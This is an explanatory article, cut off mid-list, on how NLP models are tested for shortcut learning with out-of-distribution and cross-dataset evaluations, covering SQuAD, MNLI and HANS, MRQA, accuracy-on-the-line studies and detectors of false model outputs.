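# Training on one distribution and testing on another: how NLP models are tested for generalisable solutions

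## Why a random test set cannot reveal a shortcut

Natural language processing (NLP) is the field that builds programs to read, classify, translate and write human language. Most of these programs are statistical models. Developers give a model a training set, which contains many examples of a task, each pairing an input x with a correct output or label y. A learning algorithm adjusts the model until its outputs fit these examples. To find out how the model does on new inputs, researchers score it on a test set of examples kept out of training. For decades they mostly made the two sets by randomly splitting one body of data, as Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues recount in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022).

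A random split makes statistical sense if each example, an input x with its label y, is drawn independently from the same distribution P(x, y). The training and test sets are then two samples from one distribution, so any rule fixed in advance has the same expected accuracy on both. A model that has only memorised the answers to its training examples will score badly on the test set, because those answers don't help there. This failure is called overfitting, and a random split detects it well.

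A random split also preserves accidents of data collection. If some quirk of the annotators' wording matches the label in 95% of the training examples, it also matches in about 95% of the test examples. In a test set of 10,000, chance will rarely move that figure by more than half a point. Relying on the quirk therefore helps a model about as much in testing as it did in training. A test on held-out examples from the same source is an in-distribution test, and it measures performance only on data like the training data. To measure performance on other data, researchers need an out-of-distribution (OOD) test, whose examples follow a distribution that differs from that of the training data in a known or unknown way.

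### Shortcuts in two tasks

A shortcut is a rule that predicts the label well in the training data but is not part of the task and fails when the data change. According to Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, shortcuts are most extensively documented in extractive question answering, where a model answers a question by selecting a span of words from a given passage.

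The standard dataset is SQuAD, which has more than 100,000 questions that crowdworkers wrote about Wikipedia articles. Rajpurkar and colleagues (2016) scored answers in two ways, both of which ignore punctuation and articles. Exact match is the percentage of answers identical to one of the reference answers. F1 gives credit for overlapping words. If p is the share of predicted words that occur in the reference, and r is the share of reference words that occur in the prediction, then F1 = 2pr / (p + r). For example, if the prediction is "monsoon trough" and the reference is "movement of the monsoon trough", exact match is zero, but p is 1 and r is 2/4, so F1 is 0.67. If a question has several reference answers, the highest F1 counts, and the final score is the average over questions. Human answers reached 77.0% exact match and 86.8% F1 on the test set, short of 100% mostly because people disagreed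 about inessential words like these.

One SQuAD question reads "How often is Notre Dame's the Juggler published?", and the passage says that the magazine "is released twice a year". A reader connects "released" with "published". A model could instead pick a likely span close to a word that the passage shares with the question, such as "is", which comes two words before the answer, "twice". In *Look to the Right*, Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022) measured the distance between the answer and the nearest shared word across SQuAD, and tested BERT, a pretrained language model, after training it further on the dataset. F1 was above 90 when the distance was one or two words, and about 82 when it was three or more.

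Questions with distant answers might simply be harder, so Shinoda and colleagues also trained BERT only on examples whose nearest shared word came before the answer. F1 fell only slightly, from 90.3 with the full training set to 88.4, on test questions with the shared word immediately before the answer, but it fell from 92.5 to 71.6 on those with the shared word immediately after. Because the loss was small on the word order seen in training, the smaller training set is unlikely to explain the large loss on the other.

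In natural language inference (NLI), a model decides whether a premise sentence implies a hypothesis sentence, contradicts it, or does neither. For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge". A model can get this right by predicting "implies" whenever all the words of the hypothesis occur in the premise, but this rule gives the wrong answer if the hypothesis is "The actor was paid by the judge". *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) reports how often such rules hold in MNLI, a large crowdsourced NLI dataset. In the training set, 2,158 examples supported the overlap rule and 261 contradicted it. For a narrower rule, which predicts "implies" if the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise, the counts were 1,274 and 72, so it was right in about 95% of the cases it covered.

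Even the contradicting examples may do little to keep a model from learning the overlap rule. In 133 of the 261, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in the premise "I don't care" and the hypothesis "I care". A model can label these correctly by learning a second shortcut, that a negation in the premise alone means contradiction, and still use the overlap rule for everything else.

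Much newer models can still solve NLI benchmarks superficially. Earlier work had shown that fine-tuned models keep much of their accuracy after researchers delete every noun or shuffle the words. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, repeated such experiments with eight large language models and checked whether the models had seen the benchmarks in pretraining. They found no link between this exposure and robustness to the changes. Their strongest evidence came from 368 new items that none of the models could have seen. They attribute the robustness to shortcuts in the datasets, though one model, which reasons before answering, behaved differently from the rest.

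### Where shortcuts come from

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gave the general account that most later work uses. Its toy example is a network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appear at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules work equally well on the training set and a random test set: judging by shape, judging by position, and counting white pixels, since the moons are smaller. A small fully connected network learned to judge by position. When the researchers broke the link between position and category, its accuracy fell to chance.

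Decision rules can be arranged as nested sets. Some of all possible rules fit the training data, some of those also fit an in-distribution test set, and only some of those keep working when the data change in ways that leave the task intact. Rules that fit the training data but fail the in-distribution test are overfitted. Shortcuts pass the in-distribution test but fail an out-of-distribution (OOD) test. People have to judge which rule is the intended one; in the star and moon pictures, for example, nothing marks shape as the right answer.

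A model can learn a shortcut only if the training data contains one, and adding more data of the same kind does little to remove it. If cows mostly stand on grass, a million more photographs will mostly show cows on grass. Whether the model learns the shortcut also depends on its training and design. Standard training rewards any feature that separates the labels, and once an easy feature does so, there is little pressure to find another. A convolutional network, which processes every part of an image in the same way, could not have used the position rule.

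Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, put the point in terms of learning theory. They consider a learner that picks the shortest rule consistent with n training examples. If that rule takes L bits to describe, then with probability at least 1 − δ its error is at most

(L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n.

For a rule of 1,000 bits, 100,000 examples and δ = 0.01, the bound is 0.7%, but it applies only to error on the training distribution. If a shortcut fits every training example and is shorter than the true rule, it will be selected instead and will have a lower error bound. In their experiments, models that read a whole written-out computation became accurate on the training distribution given enough data, but their accuracy collapsed on computations only modestly longer.

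### Two models with the same score

A small calculation shows how much an average can hide. Suppose a shortcut agrees with the label in 95% of the training data. Model A follows the shortcut on 40% of inputs and solves the remaining 60% properly, with 90% accuracy. Model B ignores the shortcut and is right 92% of the time. If the shortcut agrees with the label in a fraction *a* of the test examples, Model A's accuracy is

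0.4 × *a* + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.4*a* + 0.54.

| Shortcut agrees with the label in | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 95% of test examples (random split) | 92% | 92% |
| 50% | 74% | 92% |
| 5% | 56% | 92% |

The calculation assumes that A follows the shortcut equally often whether the shortcut gives the right or wrong answer, and that the change in the data does not make the task itself harder. Real tests seldom meet the second condition exactly.

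The difference between A and B is already present in the random test set. Among 1,000 test examples, the shortcut gives the right answer on 950 and the wrong answer on 50. A answers 893 of the 950 and 27 of the 50 correctly, while B answers 874 and 46, so both total 920. Someone who suspected the shortcut could pick out the 50 examples and see that A gets 54% of them right and B gets 92%. *Think Twice* (Mikula, Štefánik and colleagues, 2023) uses this idea to measure shortcut reliance in question answering. It divides held-out data by whether a known shortcut applies, then compares the model's scores on the two parts. Shortcut reliance, in this sense, is how much a model's accuracy falls on examples where a given shortcut gives the wrong answer or none.

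The measure works only for shortcuts that somebody has thought of, and only if the data contain enough exceptions to them. The stars and moons data contained none. Some of the gap may also reflect real difficulty, so Mikula and colleagues computed the same gap for human annotators and assumed that reducing a model's gap below that level means little.

Pairs like A and B occur in practice. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times, changing only the order of the examples and the random starting weights of the final classifier. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on held-out MNLI data. They then tested the models on HANS, a set of template sentences on which overlap rules often fail. Some of its items swap subject and object. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not entail "the lawyer visited the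 doctor". Accuracy on these items ranged from 0% to 66%, so MNLI scores would have been almost no help in choosing a model that handles word order correctly.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models with equally strong held-out scores. The paper documents such models behaving differently in use, in medical imaging, genomics and language.

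### What can change between training and testing

Researchers describe a distribution shift by which part of the joint probability P(x, y) changes. P(x, y) factors as P(x) P(y | x), where P(x) is how often each input x occurs and P(y | x) is how likely each label y is given that input.

Covariate shift is a change in P(x) while P(y | x) stays fixed. For example, when a model is trained on news and tested on fiction, the sentences differ but what counts as entailment stays the same.

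*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) uses "label shift" for the case in which P(y), the frequency of each label, changes but P(x | y), the distribution of inputs within each class, does not. The best prediction for a given input can still change. Suppose the word "slow" occurs in 30% of negative reviews and 10% of positive ones. If half of all reviews are negative, a review containing "slow" has a 75% probability of being negative. If only a tenth are negative, the probability is 25%, even though the word is just as common within each class as before.

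Concept shift is a change in P(y | x), so the same input can have a different label. For example, "It doesn't run" is a complaint in a software review but praise in a mascara review. Hupkes and colleagues call this "label shift", a name Lipton and colleagues use for a change in P(y), so the formula is a safer guide than the name.

Most tests for shortcuts aim at covariate shift, in which P(x) changes but the correct label of each complete input stays the same. Hupkes and colleagues classify HANS this way. In the two-model example, agreement between the shortcut and the label falls from 95% to 5% because inputs on which the shortcut gives the wrong label have become common. Only an observer who saw nothing but the shortcut feature would think that the labels had changed their meaning.

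Keeping P(y | x) fixed also keeps the test fair. If the same input had one correct label in training and another in testing, no answer would count as good generalisation. Geirhos and colleagues therefore ask that an OOD test have a clear shift and a well-defined intended solution. They add that most current models should struggle with it. This last condition helps direct research effort, but a test that every model passes can still be valid.

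### Stating the change

Data can change in many ways, and *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Natural Language Processing* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2023) reports that the field has no standard definition of an out-of-distribution (OOD) example. The claim that a model generalises is therefore incomplete unless it states the kind of change. Model B generalises to a change in how often one shortcut agrees with the label. We would need separate tests to find out whether it also works on longer inputs or on text from another decade.

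Hupkes and colleagues reviewed 449 papers with 619 generalisation experiments and proposed five axes for classifying any such experiment. Their project, GenBench, offers the scheme as a card that researchers can fill in and publish with their results.

| Axis | What it records | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation | Why the researchers run the test | Practical use; comparison with human cognition; whether the model solves the task as intended; fairness |
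| Type of generalisation | What the model should carry over | New combinations of known parts; grammatical structure; other tasks; other languages; other domains; robustness to spurious patterns |
| Type of shift | Which probabilities change | P(x); P(y given x); both; several shifts at once; a shift that the researchers assume without checking |
| Source of shift | Where the difference between the data comes from | Natural differences; a division of natural data; one generated side; fully generated data |
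| Place in the pipeline | Which stages of training and testing differ | Training and test; fine-tuning and its test; pretraining and later training; pretraining and test; several of these |

The source of the shift determines how much the experimenter controls, and so which conclusions a result can support. When the shift comes from natural differences between datasets, researchers use existing data as it is. In cross-dataset evaluation, for example, they train a model on one or more datasets and test it on others made for the same task, as the MRQA shared task did for question answering. The data are realistic, but two datasets usually differ in many ways at once, so researchers cannot tell from a lower score which difference caused it.

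Dividing natural data gives researchers more control. In a split by property, they choose something measurable, such as sentence length or date, and assign each example to training or test according to its value. They choose the cutoff but leave the examples as people wrote them.

Researchers can also construct only the training data or only the test data and keep the other natural. HANS uses template sentences to test models trained on natural data, and adversarial SQuAD adds to each test passage a distracting sentence that resembles the question. Researchers can instead plant a shortcut of known strength in the training data and estimate how much a model uses it from the gap between two scores.

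In a generated split, a grammar or a set of templates produces both the training and test data, so the designer knows exactly what the training set leaves out. According to Hupkes and colleagues, fully generated data is often the most precise way to measure a specific aspect of generalisation. But the sentences come from a small artificial language or a narrow part of a real one, so a result needs further evidence before anyone applies it to ordinary text.

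## Testing on datasets the model was not trained on

The easiest way to get a different distribution is to use a test set that other people made for the same task. By 2019 there were many for question answering, with passages from encyclopedias, news sites, web searches and textbooks. Talmor and Berant (2019) compared ten of these datasets in *MultiQA*. They fine-tuned BERT on 75,000 examples from one large dataset at a time, so that none had an advantage in size, and measured exact match on the others. The table gives their scores for four of the datasets. NewsQA has questions about CNN articles. SearchQA takes its questions from the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and TriviaQA from quiz websites, and in this comparison both use snippets of web pages as passages.

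| Trained on | Tested on SQuAD | Tested on NewsQA | Tested on SearchQA | Tested on TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 78.0 | 31.8 | 8.4 | 37.8 |
| NewsQA | 60.4 | 46.0 | 10.1 | 37.6 |
| SearchQA | 23.3 | 12.7 | 52.2 | 53.2 |
| TriviaQA | 36.3 | 18.8 | 39.2 | 60.7 |

A BERT model trained on SQuAD scores 78.0 on SQuAD and 31.8 on NewsQA, a drop of 46 points. A model trained on NewsQA itself reaches only 46.0 on NewsQA, so 32 of those points reflect how hard NewsQA is for BERT, and only 14 come from training on a different dataset. The fair comparison is between models that answer the same questions. By that measure, even the best other training dataset for each test set gave scores 31.5% lower on average than training on the target dataset.

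Transfer between datasets often depended on surface features. SearchQA and TriviaQA, which both use trivia questions and web snippets, transferred well to each other. HotpotQA and WikiHop both require a model to combine facts from several Wikipedia paragraphs, yet BERT scored 10.2 on WikiHop after training on HotpotQA, compared with 52.9 after training on WikiHop. Talmor and Berant attribute this to the wording of the questions. Crowdworkers wrote HotpotQA's questions as ordinary sentences, while WikiHop's questions are pairs of an entity and a relation from a database.

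Mixing datasets helped. BERT trained on 15,000 examples from each of five datasets, again 75,000 in total, came within 3.7% on average of BERT trained on the best single dataset. A developer who mixes datasets also doesn't have to know in advance which one is best.

### The MRQA shared task

The MRQA shared task, named after a workshop on machine reading for question answering, turned this kind of comparison into a competition. *MRQA 2019 Shared Task* (Fisch, Talmor and colleagues, 2019) converted 18 English datasets to one extractive format and divided them into three groups.

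| Datasets | What the teams received |
|---|---|
| SQuAD, NewsQA, TriviaQA, SearchQA, HotpotQA, Natural Questions | Training and development data |
| BioASQ, DROP, DuoRC, RACE, RelationExtraction, TextbookQA | Development data only |
| BioProcess, ComplexWebQuestions, MCTest, QAMR, QAST, TREC | Nothing, not even the names |

Every answer had to appear word for word in the passage, and the organisers cut passages to their first 800 tokens (roughly, words and punctuation marks). Fitting the 18 datasets to these rules required changes. RACE consists of multiple-choice questions from English exams in China, so the organisers removed the wrong options, along with questions that make no sense without them. DROP tests arithmetic and counting over paragraphs, and the organisers kept only the questions whose answer is a span of text. Where a dataset gave an answer but not its location, they marked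 every place the answer appeared in the passage.

Ten teams entered, and they could choose their pretrained model but could not train on any other question-answering data. The final ranking used the F1 score averaged over the 12 held-out datasets, with each dataset weighted equally. Most datasets had about 1,500 test questions, but BioProcess and QAST had about 220 each, so each of their questions counted nearly seven times as much.

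| System | Pretrained model | F1, development sets of the training datasets | F1, 12 held-out datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| D-Net | XLNet and ERNIE 2.0 | 84.1 | 72.5 |
| Delphi | XLNet | 82.3 | 70.8 |
| HLTC | XLNet | 81.0 | 69.0 |
| CLER | BERT-Large | 80.2 | 66.1 |
| Adv. Train | BERT-Large | 76.8 | 62.2 |
| Organisers' baseline | BERT-Large | 76.3 | 61.8 |
| Organisers' baseline | BERT-Base | 74.7 | 58.5 |
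| HierAtt | BERT-Base | 71.1 | 56.1 |

D-Net, from Baidu, won by combining two pretrained models. It beat the BERT-Large baseline by 7.8 points on the familiar datasets and 10.7 on the held-out ones. The 11 systems with published scores, including three not in the table, rank in almost the same order on both groups of datasets. The two rankings differ only by three swaps between neighbours, a rank correlation of 0.97.

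The 11.6-point gap between D-Net's two scores doesn't measure how much it lost by moving to new data, because the two averages come from different datasets. The same problem appears within the held-out half. D-Net scored 76.1 on the six hidden datasets and 68.9 on the six for which teams had development data, and every other system also did better on the hidden ones. Hiding the datasets is unlikely to have raised scores, so the hidden ones were probably easier.

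The choice of pretrained model mattered most. The top three systems all used XLNet, a newer model than BERT, and Fisch and colleagues credit this change alone with a large gain on both familiar and held-out data. A method designed specifically to improve generalisation helped much less. The Adv. Train team added a second network that predicted which dataset an example came from, based on the question-answering model's internal representation, and trained the question-answering model to make those predictions fail. The team hoped that the features left in the representation would work on any dataset. This method added 1.9 F1 points to BERT-Base but only 0.4 to BERT-Large.

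The organisers also tested how much of the baseline's weakness came from not having seen the target datasets. In a check related to inoculation by fine-tuning, they fine-tuned BERT-Large separately on the development data of each dataset in the second group and tested it on the same dataset's test questions. Its average F1 rose by 4.6 points from 57.4, still well short of D-Net's 68.9. It caught up with D-Net only on RelationExtraction, whose questions come from templates for a limited number of relations. D-Net had trained on none of these datasets but was the stronger model overall, as its lead on the familiar datasets also suggests.

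### What changes along with the dataset

If a system does well on SQuAD and badly on BioASQ, the lower score could come from a shortcut that works in one dataset and not the other, or from any of several other differences between them. SQuAD's passages come from Wikipedia and average 137 tokens, while BioASQ's come from scientific abstracts and average 248. Crowdworkers wrote SQuAD's questions with the passage in front of them, whereas biomedical experts wrote BioASQ's independently of the passages. SQuAD's annotators marked the answers in the text, while the MRQA organisers located BioASQ's answers by matching strings.

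Grouping the datasets by one property doesn't solve this, because twelve datasets are too few to average out everything else that differs between them. For example, people who write questions while looking at the passage tend to reuse its words, which may help a model that looks for shared words. Yet BERT-Large averaged higher on the five held-out datasets whose questions were written independently of the passage (63.8) than on the other seven (60.3). That higher average depends on RelationExtraction, which has template questions and passages of only 30 tokens, and on which BERT-Large scored 84.7. Without it, the average falls to 58.6, below that of the other seven.

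Converting datasets to a common format introduces further differences between them. A multiple-choice question may have several defensible answers once the options are removed. String matching also gives a model full credit for choosing the right words from the wrong part of the passage. If a passage mentions "1912" twice, once as the date of a sinking and once as the date of an election, a model that picks the election date still scores 100 on a question about the sinking. This is a problem in a study of shortcuts because the score doesn't distinguish a correct reading from a lucky match.

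### Changing only the source of the text

Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, tried to remove most of these confounds. They built four new test sets by repeating the process used to make SQuAD, with the same task instructions, pay adjusted for inflation, matched passage lengths and, where they could get it, the original processing code. The passages came from a different source for each test set: Wikipedia, the *New York Times*, Reddit posts and Amazon product reviews. They then tested more than 100 models from the SQuAD leaderboard on these sets.

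The new Wikipedia set acted as a control. Let L be a model's error, S the original test set, drawn from a distribution D, and S′ a new test set drawn from D′. The change in error splits into three parts:

L(S) − L(S′) = [L(S) − L(D)] + [L(D) − L(D′)] + [L(D′) − L(S′)]

The first bracket is the adaptivity gap. Developers had checked their models against the SQuAD test set for years and might have tuned them to its questions. The second is the effect of the new distribution, and the third is chance in sampling the new questions, about ±0.6 F1 points for a typical model on the new Wikipedia set. D′ is almost the same as D when the new passages also come from Wikipedia, so a large drop there would have pointed to tuning. Scores fell by only 1.5 points on average. Better models lost slightly more (2.7 points for the best one, 0.7 for one of the weaker ones), but scores on the new set still rose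 linearly with the old scores. Tuning should have made them level off. That left the text source as the main explanation for any larger drop on the other three sets.

| Source of passages | Average drop for models (F1) | Drop for people (F1) | Slope of the line through the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Wikipedia articles | 1.5 | 2.7 | 0.92 |
| *New York Times* | 3.8 | 0.1 | 1.02 |
| Reddit | 14.0 | 2.9 | 1.19 |
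| Amazon reviews | 17.4 | 3.0 | 1.36 |

The people in the table are the researchers themselves, who practised on 500 SQuAD questions and then answered about 1,000 from each set, so they are a demanding comparison. Models lost 17 points on Amazon reviews, while the researchers lost three, about as many as they lost on new Wikipedia articles. The reviews therefore can't have been much harder for a careful reader.

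The slope of 1.36 for Amazon reviews means that each extra F1 point on SQuAD went with about 1.36 more on the reviews, so better models had smaller gaps. BiDAF, a 2017-era model, dropped 21.0 points, from 77.2 to 56.2, while one of the best models, an XLNet variant, dropped 9.2, from 94.9 to 85.7. The top-ranked XLNet model was an exception on the *New York Times*, where it lost nearly 10 F1 points and 40 points of exact match. This suggests that it often found roughly the right place but got the start or end of the answer wrong. Other XLNet models with similar SQuAD scores did not show this drop.

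Miller and colleagues tested whether differences in the questions explained the drop in scores. About 20% of a sample of Reddit questions needed world knowledge to connect their wording to the passage, compared with 8% in SQuAD. They reweighted each model's scores on each kind of reasoning to match the new mix, but this predicted virtually none of the drop. Answer types and differences in sentence structure explained only a little of it. It therefore remained unclear why SQuAD models do so much better on newspaper text than on product reviews. Text sources also differ in several ways at once, including topic, spelling and formality, and crowdworkers ask different questions about a product than about a historical event.

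They also tested MRQA entries on the new sets. Delphi, which was trained on six datasets, beat every SQuAD-only model on Reddit and Amazon, and by a wider margin than its SQuAD score would predict. Many other MRQA models did no better than their SQuAD scores would predict, so training on more datasets does not guarantee wider generalisation.

### Accuracy along a line

If we plot each model in these results as a point, with its in-distribution score on the horizontal axis and its OOD score on the vertical, the points fall close to a line. Miller, Taori and colleagues found the same pattern in *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) across many image-classification models and datasets, with different architectures, training set sizes and training times. They also found that the relationship was weaker in some cases, including some artificial image corruptions and a set of tissue slides.

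If the linear relationship held everywhere, a researcher could predict a model's OOD score from its ordinary test score. An OOD test would then add little to a comparison between models, though it would still show how much their scores drop.

Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*, tested the idea on more than 350 models with between 11 million and 175 billion parameters. SQuAD was the in-distribution dataset. The 15 others comprised the four new SQuAD-style sets and 11 datasets from MRQA. To compare models with different SQuAD scores, the researchers used a measure called effective robustness:

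effective robustness = OOD score − β(in-distribution score)

Here β is the trend for models fully fine-tuned on SQuAD. If it predicts an OOD score of 60 for models that score 85 on SQuAD, a model that scores 85 on SQuAD and 64 OOD has an effective robustness of 4. The trend is nearly straight when both axes use the logit, ln(p / (1 − p)), which stretches the scale near 100%. On this scale, the step from 80% to 90% is about as long as the step from 90% to 95%.

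Most design choices that engineers debate made no difference to this measure. Three families of architecture followed the same trend when fine-tuned in the same way. Model size had little effect, as did methods that update only a small share of a model's parameters and two training methods designed to improve robustness.

How much a model had adapted to SQuAD did matter. Models that saw no SQuAD examples, or saw only a few in the prompt without any change to their parameters, lay well above the trend. Models fine-tuned on a small number of examples to generate the answer as text were also above it, but the advantage of the GPT-type models among them shrank as the number of examples grew from 16 to 1,024. The best fully fine-tuned model scored over 10 points higher on SQuAD than the best prompted one, but about the same on the other datasets.

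This result is what one would expect if fine-tuning on SQuAD teaches a model the dataset's peculiarities, among other things, but it doesn't prove that. SQuAD is itself an unfamiliar test set for a model that has never trained on it, so the gap between that model's scores is smaller partly by definition.

### Where the line bends or breaks

Results on individual datasets differ from the average. Awadalla and colleagues found that models scored almost as well on new Wikipedia passages as on SQuAD. On SearchQA, higher SQuAD scores came with only small gains, and most prompted models lost their advantage. On DROP, scores rose slowly until models reached about 70 F1 on SQuAD, then rose quickly.

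Results on classification tasks also depend on the test set. *GLUE-X* (2022), a benchmark with eight classification tasks and 21 pretrained models, found a linear relation in most cases, but its strength depended mainly on the OOD dataset. Some borrowed test sets are no longer difficult. *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* (2023) looked for the smallest gap that any of 19 models achieved on each pair of training and test datasets. For some pairs in sentiment analysis and NLI, a model scored over 90% on the training distribution and about as well on the other dataset. For another NLI pair, with training on SNLI and testing on DNLI, the smallest drop was from 91% to 60%. In reading comprehension, no model had both a score above 90 and a negligible gap.

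Benchmark designers can respond by picking harder datasets, which creates a selection effect. *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025) describes BOSS, a suite with three OOD datasets per task. Its designers chose these partly because they came from different sources and partly because a baseline model's score dropped on them. BOSS is therefore useful for comparing methods, but its average drop doesn't measure how much accuracy a model typically loses on new data.

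A tight line may not mean that shortcuts are rare. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues that many OOD datasets do not change the shortcuts in a way that hurts the models using them. If long answers are more often right in both datasets, a model that prefers long answers keeps its advantage in both. Such a model should fall below the line only when the shortcut fails on the OOD dataset.

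An average OOD score can also hide reliance on a shortcut. Suppose the shortcut fails on 20% of an OOD test set. Model P scores 80% in-distribution, 60% on the OOD examples where the shortcut fails and 70% on the rest. Model Q relies on the shortcut more and scores 90%, 40% and 82%. Overall, P gets 68% of the OOD set right and Q gets 74%, so Q scores higher both in-distribution and out of distribution, even though it is much worse on the examples that reveal shortcut reliance.

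Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched widely used benchmarks for such subsets and found groups of related examples, sometimes more than half of an OOD set, on which models with higher in-distribution accuracy did worse. Luck is a poor explanation for groups that large with recognisable shared content, although a search for examples that break a trend will usually find a few by luck.

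The correlation can also turn negative for a whole test set. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that noisy training data combined with task-irrelevant features can be enough to cause this. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) collects further exceptions, several from severe shifts. They include the BERT models that scored nearly the same on MNLI but very differently on HANS. HANS targets a known shortcut, whereas the MRQA datasets were not chosen to do so. The line is therefore good evidence about ordinary changes of dataset but weak evidence about any particular shortcut. Štefánik and colleagues dispute the assumption that OOD scores reveal shortcut reliance at all.

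### Fake news, sarcasm and the length of an article

Researchers still use cross-dataset tests to check classifiers with suspiciously high scores. In *When Benchmarks Mislead*, Haroon (2026) fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual pretrained model, to detect fake news in Urdu and English and sarcasm in English, using two datasets for each task. Haroon trained the model on one dataset and tested it on the other, then swapped them.

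The clearest case involves two Urdu datasets of real and fake articles. In Ax-to-Grind, fake articles average 117 words and real ones 35, because the real ones are mostly short news dispatches. In Notri-Fact, both kinds average 160 to 170 words. A model trained on Ax-to-Grind scored a macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the two classes) of 0.929 on held-out Ax-to-Grind articles. On Notri-Fact, it labelled 13,350 of 13,388 articles fake, although half were real. A model that had learned to label long articles fake would behave this way, since nearly every Notri-Fact article is long by Ax-to-Grind's standards. A model trained on Notri-Fact and tested on Ax-to-Grind scored a macro F1 of 0.771.

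The paper reports a macro F1 of 0.005 for the failed transfer, which can't be right. Accuracy was 50.1%, and a classifier that labels everything fake on balanced data has an F1 of 0.67 for the fake class and 0 for the real class, so its macro F1 is about 0.33. The published figure is consistent with the F1 of the real class alone. The model's performance did collapse, but only to chance level.

Length is a plausible cause of the collapse, but the evidence is incomplete. When Haroon cut every Ax-to-Grind article to 50 words before training and testing, macro F1 fell only from 0.929 to 0.922. Either the model can do well without much help from length, or the cut left enough of the difference in length in place, since many real articles are already shorter than 50 words. If length caused the collapse, most of it should disappear when the model trained on shortened articles is tested on shortened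 Notri-Fact articles. Until someone runs that experiment, other differences remain possible causes, such as Ax-to-Grind's focus on politics and Notri-Fact's many articles on cricket and film.

The sarcasm results fit the length account less well. Ironic and ordinary tweets in the TweetEval dataset have almost the same average length, so a model trained on them has no length shortcut to learn. The paper nevertheless predicts that such a model will collapse on longer forum posts, and attributes the collapse to length. It says in one place that this run was repeated several times and in another that it was never completed, so the near-zero score is not usable evidence. The forum posts do differ in length by class (56 words for ordinary posts and 42 for sarcastic ones), yet the model trained on them scored 0.642 on tweets, not far below the 0.688 of a model trained on tweets.

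In English fake news detection, the likely shortcut is the publisher. Every real article in the ISOT dataset comes from Reuters, and even simple classifiers based on word frequencies scored a perfect 1.000 on held-out ISOT articles, which should have raised suspicion before any test on a second dataset. Models trained on either ISOT or WELFake, a more varied dataset, were about 50% accurate on the other.

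Knowing that a model relies on the source of its data does not make the problem easy to fix. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) studies classifiers that detect malicious prompts, using leave-one-dataset-out testing, which means training on all datasets but one, testing on the one left out, and repeating this for each dataset. For a classifier built on Llama-3.1-8B, this revealed a gap of 8.4 percentage points. Seven standard remedies, some tried on only one of two models, changed accuracy by between −1.75 and +0.7 points. The worst result came from deleting the directions in the model's internal representation that identify the dataset. Apparently these directions also help separate malicious prompts from harmless ones, which may partly explain why the similar idea in MRQA gained so little.

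### Detectors of wrong answers and false statements

Researchers now also use unseen datasets to test tools that try to tell from a language model's internal activity whether its output is true. As a model processes text, each of its layers computes a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token. *DRIFT* (Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues, 2026) trains a small network to read the hidden states of one middle layer and predict whether the model will answer a question correctly. For the training labels, GPT-4o compares each of the model's answers with a reference answer.

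Bhatnagar and colleagues trained the detector on one of four question-answering datasets and tested it on the others. The score was AUROC, the probability that the detector ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so 50% is chance. Most transfers between datasets scored between 72% and 88% when the detector could read only the question, and the range was 75% to 93% when it could also read the answer. The researchers fixed the layer in advance, because choosing the best layer for each target dataset would have leaked information about the target into the detector.

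These good scores make it unlikely that the detector merely memorised features of one dataset. However, three of the four datasets consist of short factual questions with open answers, so a detector could transfer between them by relying on a cue they share. For example, it might learn that questions about obscure people usually get wrong answers. That would help in deciding when to consult a stronger model, which is one of the tool's intended uses, but it would be a judgement about the question rather than the truth of any statement. The paper says that the method detects uncertainty and cannot catch errors that come from false training data or faulty reasoning.

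In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), Levinstein and Herrmann had run a more targeted test on earlier detectors, which classified statements as true or false from a model's hidden states. Detectors trained on plain statements failed to generalise to negated ones. For example, a detector that responds to how well "Paris" and "France" go together will classify both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" as true. Testing it on new statements about rivers or chemical elements won't reveal the problem if they are all affirmative. Negation can reveal it because adding "not" reverses the correct label and leaves nearly every other word unchanged. The four datasets in *DRIFT* contain no systematic pairs of this kind, so its transfer scores don't show whether the newer detector depends on a similar cue.

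## Test examples built to break a known shortcut

Negated statements exposed a weakness in those early detectors, which judged a statement by which words go together, a shortcut that fails when the statement is negated. Some test sets are designed to expose shortcuts in the same way. Their designers pick a shortcut, produce examples on which it gives the wrong answer, and compare a model's score on them with its score on an ordinary test set. Two of the best known are adversarial SQuAD, for question answering, and HANS, for NLI.

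### A misleading sentence at the end of the passage

A model can answer many SQuAD questions by finding the sentence most like the question and picking a phrase of the right type from it, such as a name or a date. To break this shortcut, Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, added to each passage a sentence that resembles the question but doesn't answer it. The question and its correct answer stay the same.

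1. A program alters the question. It replaces nouns and adjectives with their antonyms, and names and numbers with similar ones. "ABC" becomes "NBC" and "domestic" becomes "foreign".
2. The program picks a false answer of the same type as the correct one, using a list with one ready-made answer for each of 26 types. Here the false answer is "Central Park".
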